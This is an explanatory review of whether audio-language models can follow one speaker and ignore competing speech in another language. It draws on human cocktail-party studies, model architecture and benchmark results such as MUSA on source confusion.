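# Selective auditory attention in large audio-language models: can they ignore competing speech in other languages?

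## What does it mean for a model to listen to one voice and ignore another?

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound as well as text as input and answers in text or speech. The recordings people give these models, such as meetings, phone calls or a request spoken in a busy kitchen, often contain several people talking at once, sometimes in different languages. Selective auditory attention is the ability to follow one voice and ignore the others. Psychologists have studied it in human listeners for more than seventy years, mostly under the name "cocktail party problem". Research on models is much more recent, and few researchers have tested them with a competing voice in another language. *Can Large Audio Language Models Ignore Multilingual Distractors?* (Koo, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called MUSA.

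Suppose a woman says to her phone in English, "My appointment is on Thursday at nine," while a man beside her, on a call, says in Spanish that his clinic appointment is on Tuesday at seven. The microphone picks up both voices. The woman then types, "Follow the woman's voice. When is the appointment?" She is the target, the speaker the model should follow, and the man is the distractor. The right answer is "Thursday at nine." If the model answers "Tuesday at seven," it has accurately reported what the wrong speaker said, which is a different kind of mistake from mishearing a word.

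### Cherry's two experiments

Cherry (1953) named the cocktail party problem in *Some Experiments on the Recognition of Speech*, which asked how people recognise what one person is saying while others are speaking, and on what logical basis an engineer could build a machine to do the same. In a real room, listeners can use the direction of each voice, lip movements, and differences in pitch and accent. Cherry removed nearly all of these cues by having one speaker record two messages on the same tape, so listeners had to rely on their sense of which words are likely to follow which.

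Listeners had to repeat one of the two messages aloud and could replay the tape as often as they liked. They found this very hard and replayed some phrases 10 to 20 times, but they eventually separated the messages almost entirely. Cherry then composed a pair of speeches by stringing together 150 newspaper clichés, and listeners could no longer separate them. A listener can predict the next word within a cliché, but not which cliché comes next. Listeners repeated whole clichés correctly but drew them about equally from both speeches, so they had recognised the words without keeping track of which message they belonged to.

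In the second set of experiments, Cherry played one message into the left ear and the other into the right, again in the same speaker's voice. Listeners could now repeat either message word for word without difficulty as it played, but afterwards they could say almost nothing about the other. In one version, the ignored message switched from English to German partway through. When Cherry asked what language it had been in, listeners did not know and had assumed English. They nearly always noticed a change from a male to a female voice, and always noticed a pure tone.

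So research on selective listening included a distractor in another language from the start, and listeners did not notice the language. The result is limited, because each voice was played to a separate ear and an Englishman read the German. Listeners may also still have processed speech they did not notice. When Cherry played the same passage to both ears with a delay and slowly shortened it, nearly all listeners realised that the messages matched, mostly once the delay was between two and six seconds, so they were taking in something from the ignored ear. Later experiments disagree on whether listeners also process the meaning of ignored speech. *Multi-talker background and semantic priming effect* attributes part of the disagreement to speed: one team found an effect of meaning with speech at 85 words a minute, and another found that it disappeared at 170. *The influence of complex classroom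 noise on auditory selective attention* notes that attention can also switch involuntarily, for instance when somebody calls the listener's name.

In dichotic listening, each ear receives a different voice, while in diotic listening both ears receive the same signal, which in these experiments is the mixture of voices. *A Data‐Limit Account of Release From Masking During Speech‐on‐Speech Listening* (Knight, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two tasks involved in following a voice. The listener has to split the sound into separate streams, and then attend to one stream while inhibiting the other. Playing one voice to each ear largely separates the streams for the listener, whereas a diotic mixture requires the listener to do both tasks. The tasks are not cleanly sequential, because grouping sounds into streams interacts closely with attention, according to *The cocktail-party problem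 revisited* (Bronkhorst, 2015).

A model may never receive the dichotic version. According to Google's developer documentation, Gemini combines multi-channel audio into a single channel. A stereo file with the woman on the left and the man on the right would therefore be mixed before the model processed it, turning Cherry's easy experiment into the hard one.

### From waveform to answer

*Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a three-part design that most audio-language models share. The recording starts as a waveform, a long list of numbers that trace air pressure over time. An audio encoder, often first trained to transcribe speech, turns the waveform into a much shorter sequence of vectors, each describing a brief stretch of sound. An adapter then converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words.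 Finally, the language model, usually first trained on text alone, takes in the audio vectors and the written instruction and produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

Some models use discrete tokens instead of continuous vectors, representing each stretch of sound with an entry from a fixed set. This makes speech easier to generate but loses some fine acoustic detail. Both kinds of model have the same basic layout. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a frozen encoder, a light adapter and a large text-trained decoder in which text and audio tokens can share one sequence. *Audio Flamingo Next* (2026) has the same layout with an encoder based on Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, which its developers trained further on transcribed recordings of several talkers.

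For a worked case it is easier to go back to an older system built for exactly this situation. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Can Transcribe Speech in Multi-Talker Scenarios with Versatile Instructions*, gave their model, MT-LLM, two encoders: Whisper, which is sensitive to the content of speech, and WavLM, whose layers also capture what a voice sounds like. The adapters deliver one step for every 80 milliseconds. If the woman's and the man's sentences overlap for four seconds, the language model receives 50 steps. Training then maximises

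p(Y | X, I) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | X, I, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where X is the recording, I is the written instruction, and Y is the output text made up of tokens yₜ. No symbol in the formula stands for a speaker. There are 50 steps for the two people together, and a single step may carry part of "Thursday" and part of "martes" (Spanish for Tuesday) at once. A play script prints a name in front of every line. The sequence that reaches the language model has no such column.

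Even so, the model keeps much of the information that distinguishes one voice from another. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured this using separate utterances, not mixtures. It divided the distance between the internal representations of two people saying the same words by the distance for one person saying different words, so a ratio of 1 would mean that voice and wording count equally. With a small Whisper encoder, the ratio was 0.84 at the encoder's output and about 0.90 at the end of the language model, so wording counted for more than voice at both points.

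Richer voice information also seems to help with overlap. When Meng and colleagues added WavLM to a Whisper-only version of their system, the word error rate (wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken) fell from 6.6% to 5.5% on two overlapping English voices and from 16.1% to 10.7% on three. The cues are therefore present, but the model has to infer from them which speaker is which.

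### Two meanings of "attention"

The language model in the last stage is a transformer. Its central operation is called attention, but the name alone does not show that selective attention is built in.

*The neuroscience of transformers* (König and Negrello, 2026) describes how attention works in these models. Every position in the sequence produces a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key scores how relevant the second is to the first. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. Each such computation is called a head, and a model runs many of them in every layer. The model does this for any input, including a recording with a single speaker and nothing to ignore.

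Psychologists mean something else. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, defines attention as the ability to control limited computational resources flexibly, and warns that its relation to the machine-learning tool is not always clear. One difference concerns where a goal can act. In the brain, top-down attention means that signals from higher regions modulate the areas that process the senses, as *From generative AI to the brain* puts it, whereas König and Negrello point out that a standard transformer block receives no such feedback during a pass. In the usual audio-language model the encoder works on the sound alone, and the instruction "Follow the woman's voice" meets the audio only in the language model. The man's sentence gets the same treatment up to that point as it would if the user had asked about him. Jiang, Dindar and colleagues (2025),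 in *AAD-LLM*, say much the same of auditory language models in general: they process all sound inputs equally, whoever the listener happens to be following. (There are exceptions. Wang and colleagues mention a design that chooses among encoders according to the prompt.)

Attention weights alone cannot separate overlapping voices. Each weight applies to a position in the sequence, which in audio is a moment in time. If both people are talking during step 20, a large weight on step 20 brings in both voices. The model can still separate them, because the matrices that produce the values may pick out one part of a vector and suppress another.

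*Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) also provides direct evidence that weight and selection are distinct. Das gave three models recordings in which six people read English passages in turn, without overlap, and asked for a description of what one of them talked about. The models described the right speaker on 6% to 16% of trials, below the 16.7% expected from guessing, which was possible because some descriptions matched none of the speakers. Das then added a fixed bias to the attention scores of 100 heads, without any training, to push them towards a chosen speaker and away from the other five. With this bias, the models described the chosen speaker on 90.7% to 99.0% of trials. What the speaker said was therefore already available inside the models, but the ordinary request had failed to select it.

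The obvious heads to push are those that already put the most attention on the requested speaker. When Das pushed them, it worked fairly well in two of the models, at 65% and 81%. In the third, Ultravox, it gave 1.7%, while pushing the heads whose attention changed most with the question gave 99.0%. The two sets of Ultravox heads are about seventeen layers apart, so depth may explain some of the gap. Still, a plot showing heavy attention on the woman's words is weak evidence that the model is following her.

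### How loud is the other voice?

Researchers usually build test recordings by adding two clean ones together:

x = s + a·d

Here s is the target's waveform, d is the distractor's, and a is a gain that sets how loud the distractor comes out. The power of a waveform, P, is the average of its squared values, which is why the gain appears squared in the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = 10 log₁₀( Pₛ / (a² P_d) )

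The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), measured in decibels, strictly compares the target with everything else in the recording. When everything else is competing speech, the SNR equals the signal-to-interference ratio (SIR), which is the preferred term in some papers.

Suppose the woman's and the man's clean recordings have equal power. At 0 dB the logarithm is zero, so the ratio is 1, a = 1, and the tester adds the two recordings unchanged. At −10 dB the ratio is one tenth, so a² = 10 and a is about 3.16. Multiplying the man's waveform by a then gives it ten times the woman's power.

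| SNR | Gain a, for recordings of equal power | Distractor's power relative to the target's | Target's share of the total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 dB | 0.32 | one tenth | 91% |
| 0 dB | 1 | equal | 50% |
| −10 dB | 3.16 | ten times | 9% |

The gain depends on the recordings as well as on the SNR. If the man's clean recording had been twice as powerful as the woman's, a gain of 2.24 would have been enough to reach −10 dB.

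The sign of the SNR is easy to misread. In *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs*, Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2025) mixed in background speech at "-10dB relative to the main speaker", meaning that the background was 10 dB quieter. In the notation above, that is an SNR of +10 dB, the top row of the table, and a much easier condition than an SNR of −10 dB.

The SNR alone does not determine how hard a mixture is, because it is an average. Two mixtures at 0 dB can differ a great deal in difficulty if, in one of them, one speaker keeps pausing and leaves the other's words exposed. To avoid this, Kankanala, Chandra and Ganapathy (2025), in *Benchmarking Humans and Machines on Complex Multilingual Speech Understanding Tasks*, capped silences at 150 milliseconds and balanced the voices to an average of 0 dB over segments of 50 milliseconds. The room also affects difficulty.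 Adding two clean recordings together produces no echo, so Zhan and colleagues added the reverberation of a meeting room to their artificial mixtures.

### Four abilities that tests tend to run together

If the model tells the woman that her appointment is on Tuesday at seven, several different things may have gone wrong.

A model that answers wrongly may have failed to recognise the target speaker's words. Overlapping speech can cause this even when everyone is speaking the same language. Meng and colleagues ran SALMONN, an earlier general-purpose audio-language model, on English speech and got a word error rate of 2.4% with one voice, 32.9% with two and 45.9% with three. MT-LLM, which was trained on speech mixtures, got 2.3%, 5.2% and 10.2%. If a model cannot make out the target, we cannot tell whether it would have ignored the distractor, so a wrong answer in a very noisy condition is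 weak evidence about selection.

Or the model may have recognised both sentences but assigned them to the wrong people. This is a failure of source attribution, which means deciding which voice said what and which voice is the target. Cherry's listeners had this problem with the clichés. Meng and colleagues measured it by first having MT-LLM transcribe every speaker and keeping the transcript that best matched the correct one, so that picking the wrong person could not count against the model. Then they asked it to transcribe only one speaker. When the instruction identified that speaker by order of appearance, the error rate rose from 5.7% to 9.0%. When it identified the speaker by sex, the rate rose only from 4.9% to 5.5%.

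Those figures come from English mixtures. On mixtures of English and German, with language as the clue, the rate went from 21.0% to 21.8%, so the model rarely picked the wrong voice, even though it made far more word errors (its German training speech was scarce and noisy). That model was trained for the task, but general models are still weak at speaker attribution. *MSU-Bench* (2026) tested nine of them on conversations with several speakers and found overall scores from 0.19 to 0.77. It lists speaker attribution among the tasks that are still hard for most open models.

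A third possibility is that the model could have transcribed both people and labelled them correctly, if asked, but still took its answer from the man. Source confusion means giving an answer that is true of the distractor's speech but not of the target's, and Koo reports that this error dominates when models face English, Spanish, Korean or Chinese distractors. A test can catch it only if the distractor offers a plausible answer to the same question. If the man had been talking about football, the recording would have contained only one plausible answer to "When is the appointment?", and a model that ignored neither speaker would have scored full marks. Kankanala and colleagues tell the model which speaker to follow, ask about both speakers, and score the two sets of answers separately. In their mixtures, both speakers use the same language.

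The last ability is withholding. Suppose the woman gets her correct answer, and somebody then asks the phone when the man's appointment is. The man is a bystander, a person whose speech is recorded although he is not using the system. A model that hears him well and knows which words are his is now more likely to reveal the answer, "Tuesday at seven, at the clinic". In the English-language test by Zhan and colleagues, the correct response to such a question is "I don't know" whenever the instruction limits the model to the main speaker. They also ask the questions without that limit, and then only the true answer counts as correct. This distinguishes a model that protects the man's privacy from one that cannot make out his words.

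## Is a competing voice in another language easier for people to ignore?

In most experiments, people find a competing voice easier to ignore when it is in a different language from the voice they are following. For example, people listening to an English voice make fewer mistakes when the competing talker speaks Mandarin rather than English. The reason is less settled, and it matters here because only some of the explanations would also apply to a model that has learned dozens of languages.

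Hearing researchers call the harm that one sound does to the perception of another "masking", and they distinguish two kinds. Energetic masking comes from physical overlap between the sounds. If the man in the earlier example says "martes" just as the woman says "Thursday", and both words have energy at the same frequencies, his word can cover parts of hers in the listener's inner ear. Informational masking is the harm that this overlap does not explain. For example, the listener may hear the woman well enough but attach one of the man's syllables to her sentence, or start following what he is saying.

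A distractor in another language could reduce either kind of interference. Its sounds and rhythm differ from the target's, so it may overlap less with the target or be easier to tell apart from it. A listener who doesn't know the language also can't be distracted by its meaning.

### Is it the meaning or the resemblance?

Van Engen and Bradlow (2007), in *Sentence recognition in native- and foreign-language multi-talker background noise*, played English sentences to native English listeners over babble, a recording of several people talking at once. Listeners recognized less over six voices than over two, whether the babble was in English or Mandarin. The language made a difference with two voices, where English babble interfered more than Mandarin. Six voices presumably leave few gaps and blur each other's words, so listeners can understand little of the babble in any language.

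Two hypotheses could explain the two-voice result. English babble may do more harm because the listeners understand it (the known-language hypothesis) or because it resembles the target (the linguistic similarity hypothesis). Results from English speakers who know no Mandarin cannot distinguish between the two, because English is both the language they know and the language of the target.

Researchers can get around this by adding a third language that resembles English but that listeners don't know. *Masking release due to linguistic and phonetic dissimilarity* (Calandruccio, Brouwer and colleagues, 2013) tested 32 English monolinguals and found that Dutch distractors interfered more than Mandarin ones, as the similarity hypothesis predicts. *Revisiting the target-masker linguistic similarity hypothesis* (Brown, Dillman-Hasso and colleagues, 2022) did not replicate this result in four experiments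 with 650 participants. English distractors interfered more than Dutch or Mandarin ones in every experiment, but Dutch never interfered more than Mandarin.

In two of those experiments, participants lip-read the target and heard only the distractor, so the two voices could not overlap in the ear. English distractors still interfered the most. Energetic masking therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

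### Listeners who know both languages

The other way to separate the hypotheses is to test bilinguals. For *The time-course of linguistic interference during native and non-native speech-in-speech listening*, Mepham, Bi and Mattys (2022) had one bilingual woman record the distractors in English and Mandarin, then altered her pitch and apparent vocal tract length to make two voices in each language. They also played the distractors backwards. Reversed speech keeps the average mix of frequencies but means nothing, so the extra harm from forward speech is an estimate of how much it matters that the distractor is real speech.

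At a signal-to-noise ratio of −3 dB, 32 native English speakers listening to English sentences got 47% of the keywords right when the competing speech was Mandarin and 38% when it was English. These averages include competing speech played backward. The gap between forward and backward speech was wider for English, and scores did not differ reliably between backward Mandarin and backward English, so average frequency content probably does not explain the higher scores with Mandarin.

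Next, 36 native Mandarin speakers who also knew English followed Mandarin sentences. They scored 58% when the competing speech was in English and 42% when it was in Mandarin. These listeners understood both languages, so if interference depended on understanding the competing speech, the two should have interfered about equally. Mandarin interfered more, which favours similarity to the target as the explanation, at least where similarity means being in the same language.

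The pattern weakened when 30 Mandarin speakers had to follow English. Forward speech did about as much extra harm in one language as in the other, which fits the known-language hypothesis better. But Mepham and colleagues had raised the SNR by 9 dB, to +6 dB, to keep the task manageable for this group, and such a large change makes the comparison with the first two groups shaky. Brouwer, Van Engen and colleagues (2012) reported a result that points partly the other way in *Linguistic contributions to speech-on-speech masking for native and non-native listeners*. Dutch speakers following English did worse against English than against Dutch, their own language, though the difference was smaller than for English monolinguals.

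Task difficulty also seems to matter, and may predict better than SNR whether the distractor's language makes a difference. In 2010, Calandruccio's team found that English distractors lowered scores more than Mandarin ones at −5 dB but not at −3 dB. Mepham and colleagues, using similar materials, found the difference at −3 dB, but their listeners scored no better there than the earlier group had at −5 dB.

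### One man speaking both languages

All of these designs leave some difference between the target voice and the distractor voices. Smith, Holt and Dick (2024), in *A one-man bilingual cocktail party*, removed it by having one fluent Mandarin–English speaker record everything. In each trial, two of his phrases play at once, with the same mixture in both ears. One might be "Ready Baron, go to red two now", and the other has the same form with a different name, colour and number. Listeners follow the phrase containing "Baron" and click its colour and number on a grid of 24 squares, so a guess is right about 4% of the time. The experimenters stretched or shortened all phrases to the same length, which leaves few pauses in the distractor when the target is easier to hear. The wording doesn't help listeners predict the next word.

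In the first experiment, the target was always English and the SNR ranged from −6 to +6 dB. The listeners were 28 English speakers who knew no Mandarin and 30 Mandarin–English bilinguals. With an English distractor, both groups were near chance at 0 dB and below. Accuracy was on average 53.5 percentage points higher with a Mandarin distractor. Listeners who knew no Mandarin scored about 20 points higher against Mandarin at −6 dB than against English at +6 dB, even though the Mandarin distractor was about 16 times as powerful relative to the target. For bilinguals, the difference was 8.5 points.

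The competing voice's language affected performance at every SNR tested, but knowing that language hurt performance only when listening was harder, at +3 dB and below. At +6 dB, bilinguals did as well against Mandarin as people who could not understand it. They did 8 points worse than those people at 0 dB and 12.5 points worse at −6 dB.

A second experiment gave 29 bilinguals all four combinations, at −3, 0 and +3 dB. The table shows their average accuracy.

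| Target | Mandarin distractor | English distractor |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 38% | 84% |
| English | 77% | 23% |

These listeners knew both languages and still gained 45 to 54 points when the languages differed. Smith and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to differences in sound between the languages and a smaller part to comprehension. The languages sounded different even though the same man spoke both. His average pitch was about 208 Hz in English and 188 Hz in Mandarin, and Mandarin also uses pitch to distinguish words.

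But the size of the effect depends heavily on the task. When listeners hear one man saying two nearly identical English phrases at once, they have very little to tell the phrases apart, so a change of language helps a lot. Mepham and colleagues used ordinary sentences and somewhat different voices, and found effects of 9 and 15 points. The smaller figures are probably the better guide for a kitchen where the woman and the man already sound different.

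When an English distractor was louder than the target, most wrong answers were the distractor's own colour and number. Bilinguals occasionally made the same error across languages, clicking the colour and number the distractor had named in Mandarin while they were trying to follow English. In these cases, they translated the distractor's words and confused them with the target's. Such errors were a small share of the bilinguals' mistakes, and in the second experiment that share was close to zero whenever the languages differed.

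### A model may have no foreign language

These results all come from human listeners, so applying them to audio-language models is an inference. A distractor in another language can be easier for a person to ignore for two reasons: it sounds different from the target, and the person may not understand it. The second advantage is lost for a model trained on many languages. Such a model can get as much content from the man's Spanish as from the woman's English, so neither language may be foreign to it.

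Bilinguals are therefore the closest human comparison. They lost some of the benefit of the competing voice being in another language but kept most of it, which suggests that a multilingual model should still find a Spanish distractor easier to ignore than an English one, if it uses differences in sound as well as people do. That condition could easily fail, because wording counts for more than voice inside some models. If a model makes little use of acoustic differences, a change of language helps it little, and it may answer an English question from Spanish speech. Bilingual listeners rarely made this error, but Koo reports it as the main error in MUSA.

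The inference can be tested because models learn some languages from far more speech than others. If it is right, a distractor in a language the model knows well should cause more source confusion than one in a language it barely knows, at the same SNR and in the same voice. Equal performance against both would count against the inference.

### A network that learned to follow a voice

*Optimized feature gains explain and predict successes and failures of human selective listening* (Griffith, Hess and McDermott, 2026) gives a fairly clear answer to the separate question of whether a machine can learn selective listening at all. Its network, which is not a language model, first receives two seconds of the target speaker alone, the cue, and then two seconds of a mixture in which that speaker says something else. It must identify which of 800 English words the target speaker says in the middle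 of the mixture.

The sound passes through a simulated cochlea and then a series of stages, each of which computes many features of the sound. Selection works by turning some of these features up and others down:

1. The cue goes through the network, and at each stage the network averages every feature's activity over the two seconds. The averages serve as a memory of what the voice sounds like and where it comes from.
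2. A function converts each average, m, into a gain, g, the number by which the network will multiply that feature.
3. The mixture goes through the same network. At each stage the network multiplies every feature by its gain, and the next stage rescales the result before processing it further.

The function is

g = θ₁ + (1 − θ₁) / (1 + exp(−θ₂(m − θ₃))).

Training sets the three θ values separately for each stage. When θ₂ is positive, θ₁ is the lowest possible gain, θ₂ controls how sharply the gain rises, and θ₃ is the level of activity around which it rises. Suppose, with invented values, that θ₁ = 0.2, θ₂ = 4 and θ₃ = 1. A feature that was strong in the woman's cue, at m = 2, gets a gain of 0.99, while one that was weak, at m = 0.2, gets 0.23. When both voices arrive together, the gain on the strong feature is therefore about four times the gain on the weak one.

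Unlike a transformer's attention weights, the gains apply to features and stay the same throughout the mixture. They can therefore favour one of two people speaking at the same instant, but only through features that the two voices don't share.

Griffith and colleagues trained the network on almost four million examples with up to six competing sounds. They trained it only to report the correct words, without using any data on human behaviour. They then tested the network and 195 native English speakers on the same task, at SNRs from −9 to +3 dB. The network did about as well as people against one competing talker. Both did better when the two talkers differed in sex, and reported the distractor's words more often when the talkers were of the same sex or the SNR was lower. In another experiment, both had much more trouble separating voices when everyone whispered. People confused the talkers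 slightly more often than the network did, perhaps because their concentration lapsed.

A system optimised for the task makes these errors too, so some human failures probably come from the similarity between voices rather than a poor listening strategy. The network also predicted effects that nobody had documented in people. For example, its performance improved much more when a distractor was moved sideways than when it was moved up or down, and a new experiment with 33 listeners confirmed this.

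Both people and the network also did better against Mandarin than against English. This is the only mixed-language result in the study, and it is weak evidence about multilingual models. All the speech in training was English, so the network was like a listener who has never learned Mandarin. The English and Mandarin distractors also came from different collections of recordings, so part of the advantage may be due to recording quality or the particular speakers. Because every permitted answer was an English word, the network could not answer in Mandarin or, as Smith's bilinguals sometimes did, translate.

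Across all the experiments, the network's scores typically differed from people's by 7 percentage points. The gap rose to 16 when the network received the cue as extra input without any built-in gains, and to 22 when the gains acted only at the last stage. That last version got no benefit from separating the voices in space. A typical audio-language model also brings in the instruction late, but it still has many layers left in which to select a voice, so the parallel is loose. Griffith and colleagues think that a large enough network without built-in gains could probably learn to do the same thing from enough data.

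So a machine can learn to listen selectively about as well as people do if it is trained on mixtures and told whom to follow. MT-LLM's low error rates on overlapping speech also suggest this. However, Griffith and colleagues' model needs a clean sample of the target's voice and cannot act on an instruction such as "Follow the woman's voice."

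## Do models answer from the wrong voice when the distractor speaks another language?

Models do answer from the wrong voice when the distractor speaks another language, according to MUSA, the one benchmark that seems to test this directly. Koo released it as a preprint in May 2026, with results for two closed models and four open-weight models. Models scored well when the target spoke alone, but their accuracy fell when a second voice was added at severe SNRs. Most of the mistakes were source confusion, where the model answered from the competing voice. The closest other test, by Kankanala and colleagues, also covers several languages, but both voices in each mixture speak the same one.

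An older system suggests almost the opposite. In 2024, Meng and colleagues trained MT-LLM to transcribe only the English speaker or only the German one, and it hardly ever transcribed the wrong speaker. Both results can be right because the models faced different tasks.

### What MUSA tests

Each item in MUSA has an English target dialogue and a distractor in English, Spanish, Korean or Chinese. The distractor is "semantically plausible", so a model that follows it will find something that sounds like an answer.

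Koo ran the models in three settings. In the first, they heard the target alone, which shows whether they can understand the dialogue at all. In the last, they heard the raw mixture at controlled SNRs. If a model passes the first and fails the last, the distractor hurt its performance. The distractor may have covered the target's words, or the model may have heard both voices and answered from the wrong one.

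The middle setting helps to tell these apart. A separation program splits the mixture into tracks, which the models then work from. This reduced the overlap, but the models often still answered confidently from the wrong track.

It is easy to see how this happens in the kitchen example. After separation, one track contains a woman saying "Thursday at nine" and the other contains a man saying "martes a las siete". Both are now easy to make out, but neither carries a label that identifies it as the target, so the model still has to work out whose words are whose. Cherry's listeners were in a similar position with the newspaper clichés. (Whether a better pointer to the speaker would fix this is a question about remedies.)

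If source confusion across languages is common, it also shows that models process the meaning of the speech they were supposed to ignore, which same-language errors don't show. To answer "Tuesday at seven" from the man's Spanish, a model has to understand the Spanish, translate it into English and attach it to a question about the woman. A model that treated the Spanish as noise could give that answer only by luck. Smith's bilinguals rarely made such errors.

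### How a wrong answer reveals its cause

MUSA's format may differ, but suppose a test has four options per question: the right answer, one that is true of the distractor, and two that are true of neither voice. A model that couldn't hear the target and guessed at random would spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, so about a third of those errors would match the distractor.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, picks the distractor's answer 30 times, and picks each of the other two options 5 times. If its 40 errors were random picks among the three wrong options, about 13 would match the distractor, with a standard deviation of 3, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 30 matches.

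The same counts give a rough estimate of how often each thing happened. If the model guesses evenly when it has no idea, the two unrelated options show how many guesses each option attracts, which is about 5. Then

source confusions ≈ D − O = 30 − 5 = 25,

where D is the number of answers that match the distractor and O is the average for the unrelated wrong options. By the same reasoning, about 5 of the 60 right answers were lucky guesses. The model heard and chose correctly 55 times, followed the wrong voice 25 times, and guessed 20 times.

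The weak point of using one third as the chance rate for wrong-speaker errors is the assumption that all three wrong options are equally tempting. In *MSU-Bench*, which tests models on conversations, one wrong option attributes something from the dialogue to the wrong speaker, another is plausible but unsupported by the recording, and the third is "unknown". Some models may almost never choose "unknown" and would therefore put half of their random errors on the wrong-speaker option. For those models, a share of 50% would not be evidence of confusing the speakers, even though it is well above a third.

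A safer baseline is how often the model picks the distractor's answer to the same questions when the distractor is silent. MUSA's single-voice setting could provide this baseline if the questions and options are the same in all three settings.

*MSI-Bench* (2026) uses a judge to sort free-form answers to questions about background speech, where the quieter voice can be the target and the foreground the distractor. One of its four answer categories is giving the foreground fact instead of the overheard one. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT Audio 1.5 and GPT Realtime 2.1 together, the share of such answers rose from 6.9% (about 20 of 288) at +8 dB to 18.4% (about 53 of 288) at −8 dB. The benchmark has a separate Mandarin split, so the voices in any one recording presumably share a language.

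The *MSI-Bench* result is a reason to interpret MUSA's results with some care, because source confusion and a bad SNR are not independent. If the distractor has ten times the target's power, a model may answer from the distractor simply because it can hear little else. This is still source confusion, and still a bad answer, since the model could have replied that it couldn't make out the woman. But the cause is closer to failing to hear the target than to failing to select it. The separated setting is therefore probably the more informative part of MUSA, because the models still answered from the wrong track when there was less overlap.

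### Which distractor language does the most harm?

Koo's abstract reports source confusion for all four distractor languages together, so it does not show how the confusions divide among them. English distractors might account for most and Korean ones for few, or the four might be about equal.

The human results point to English as the worst, and for a model it may also matter how well it knows the distractor's language. An indirect hint comes from *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen*, which has no competing voices at all. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) instead sets speech against written text that contradicts it and counts how often a model goes with the text. Here are three of its four models:

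| Language of the speech | Gemini | GPT-4o | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.1% | 11.3% | 69.2% |
| Italian | 8.9% | 21.4% | 70.4% |
| Japanese | 30.2% | 30.2% | 51.8% |
| Chinese | 31.8% | 42.8% | 56.2% |

Gemini and GPT-4o followed the text over the speech about four times as often when the speech was Chinese as when it was English, so Chinese speech influenced their answers less. If this held with two voices, a Chinese distractor would distract these models from an English target less than an English distractor would. Qwen2-Audio shows the reverse pattern, so the prediction for that model is the opposite. These results don't come from a test of selective attention, and the languages don't include Spanish or Korean. But they suggest that the most harmful distractor language may differ from model to model, which an average over six models could hide.

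The target in MUSA is always English, so a model that simply prefers English would do well against Spanish, Korean and Chinese distractors without following the instructions. Only the items with two English dialogues rule this out. The design also omits a case that matters to many users, in which someone asks a question in Spanish while an English television programme plays behind them. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, tested their bilinguals on all four combinations of target and distractor language.

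### A system that chose its speaker by language

Meng and colleagues tested MT-LLM on mixed English and German speech, with targets in both languages. They told the model which language to transcribe and again used the best-matching transcript for comparison. The gap between the two scores is roughly how much accuracy the model loses by having to choose between the voices.

With two speakers the price was small, 21.8% against 21.0%. With three it nearly vanished, at 24.1% against 24.0%.

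These gaps convert into an approximate rate of wrong choices. Suppose the model picks the wrong person in a fraction p of cases, and the wrong person's words give a word error rate of about 100%. Then, for two speakers,

21.8 = (1 − p) × 21.0 + p × 100,

which gives p ≈ 0.01, or one wrong choice in a hundred. The table applies the same sum to the other clues that the model received. Only the first row involves two languages.

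| Clue in the instruction | Two speakers: best match → instructed | Implied wrong choices | Three speakers: best match → instructed | Implied wrong choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language (English or German) | 21.0% → 21.8% | 1.0% | 24.0% → 24.1% | 0.1% |
| Sex | 4.9% → 5.5% | 0.6% | 12.4% → 15.0% | 3.0% |
| A word the person says | 4.8% → 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.7% → 12.6% | 3.2% |
| A sample of the voice | 5.5% → 6.7% | 1.3% | 12.0% → 16.2% | 4.8% |
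| Order of appearance | 5.7% → 9.0% | 3.5% | 11.7% → 15.4% | 4.2% |

The implied rates are rough estimates. A model that focuses on one speaker may transcribe that speaker slightly better, which would hide some wrong choices, and a difference of 0.1 points from a base of 24% is very small. Still, language was an average cue with two speakers and clearly the best cue with three.

MT-LLM did well where MUSA's models did badly, and the obvious difference is training. MT-LLM was trained on about 6,300 hours of speech, including mixtures made for exactly these instructions. It also only had to transcribe, whereas MUSA's models had to answer a question, and the distractor contained a ready-made answer to it. MT-LLM shows that an encoder, an adapter and a language model can learn to select a voice by its language, but not that a general-purpose model does so when asked.

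It also doesn't show which part of the system did the selecting. Adding WavLM, the encoder that also captures the sound of the voice, reduced errors on overlapping English speech by 17% with two speakers and 34% with three. But it also reduced errors by 44% with a single English speaker, from 4.3% to 2.4%, so some of the benefit must come from better recognition in general. Meng and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on the English–German mixtures, so it is unclear whether the model needed WavLM to tell the languages apart.

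### Did it follow the language or the microphone?

MT-LLM's English speech came from LibriSpeech and its German speech from CoVoST 2, which was noisier. The model could therefore have learned to follow the cleaner or noisier recording while appearing to follow a language. Nobody has tested MT-LLM for this, but research on source separation gives good reason to take the possibility seriously.

In *Disentangling the Impacts of Language and Channel Variability on Speech Separation Networks*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested a network trained only on English mixtures. It improved each voice by 17.1 dB when both speakers used English, 14.8 dB when both used Mandarin, and 18.1 dB when one used each language. The mixed-language pairs were the easiest to separate, but they also combined recordings from two corpora.

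To separate the effect of language from that of recording equipment, they took recordings of the same Taiwanese students speaking either English or a mix of English and Mandarin, all through microphones in the same collection. The same network gained 4.5 dB on the English and 4.8 dB on the mix, so the language made almost no difference. They then used a collection of Taiwanese speech recorded on six simultaneous channels, with one each from a condenser microphone, a lapel microphone, Apple devices and Android phones, and two from a stereo microphone. For the same people saying the same words, the gain ranged from 0.8 dB on Apple phones and tablets to 9.2 dB on a close condenser microphone, so the equipment mattered far more than the language. One weakness is that the students switched languages within an utterance, so this part never tested an English voice against a Mandarin one.

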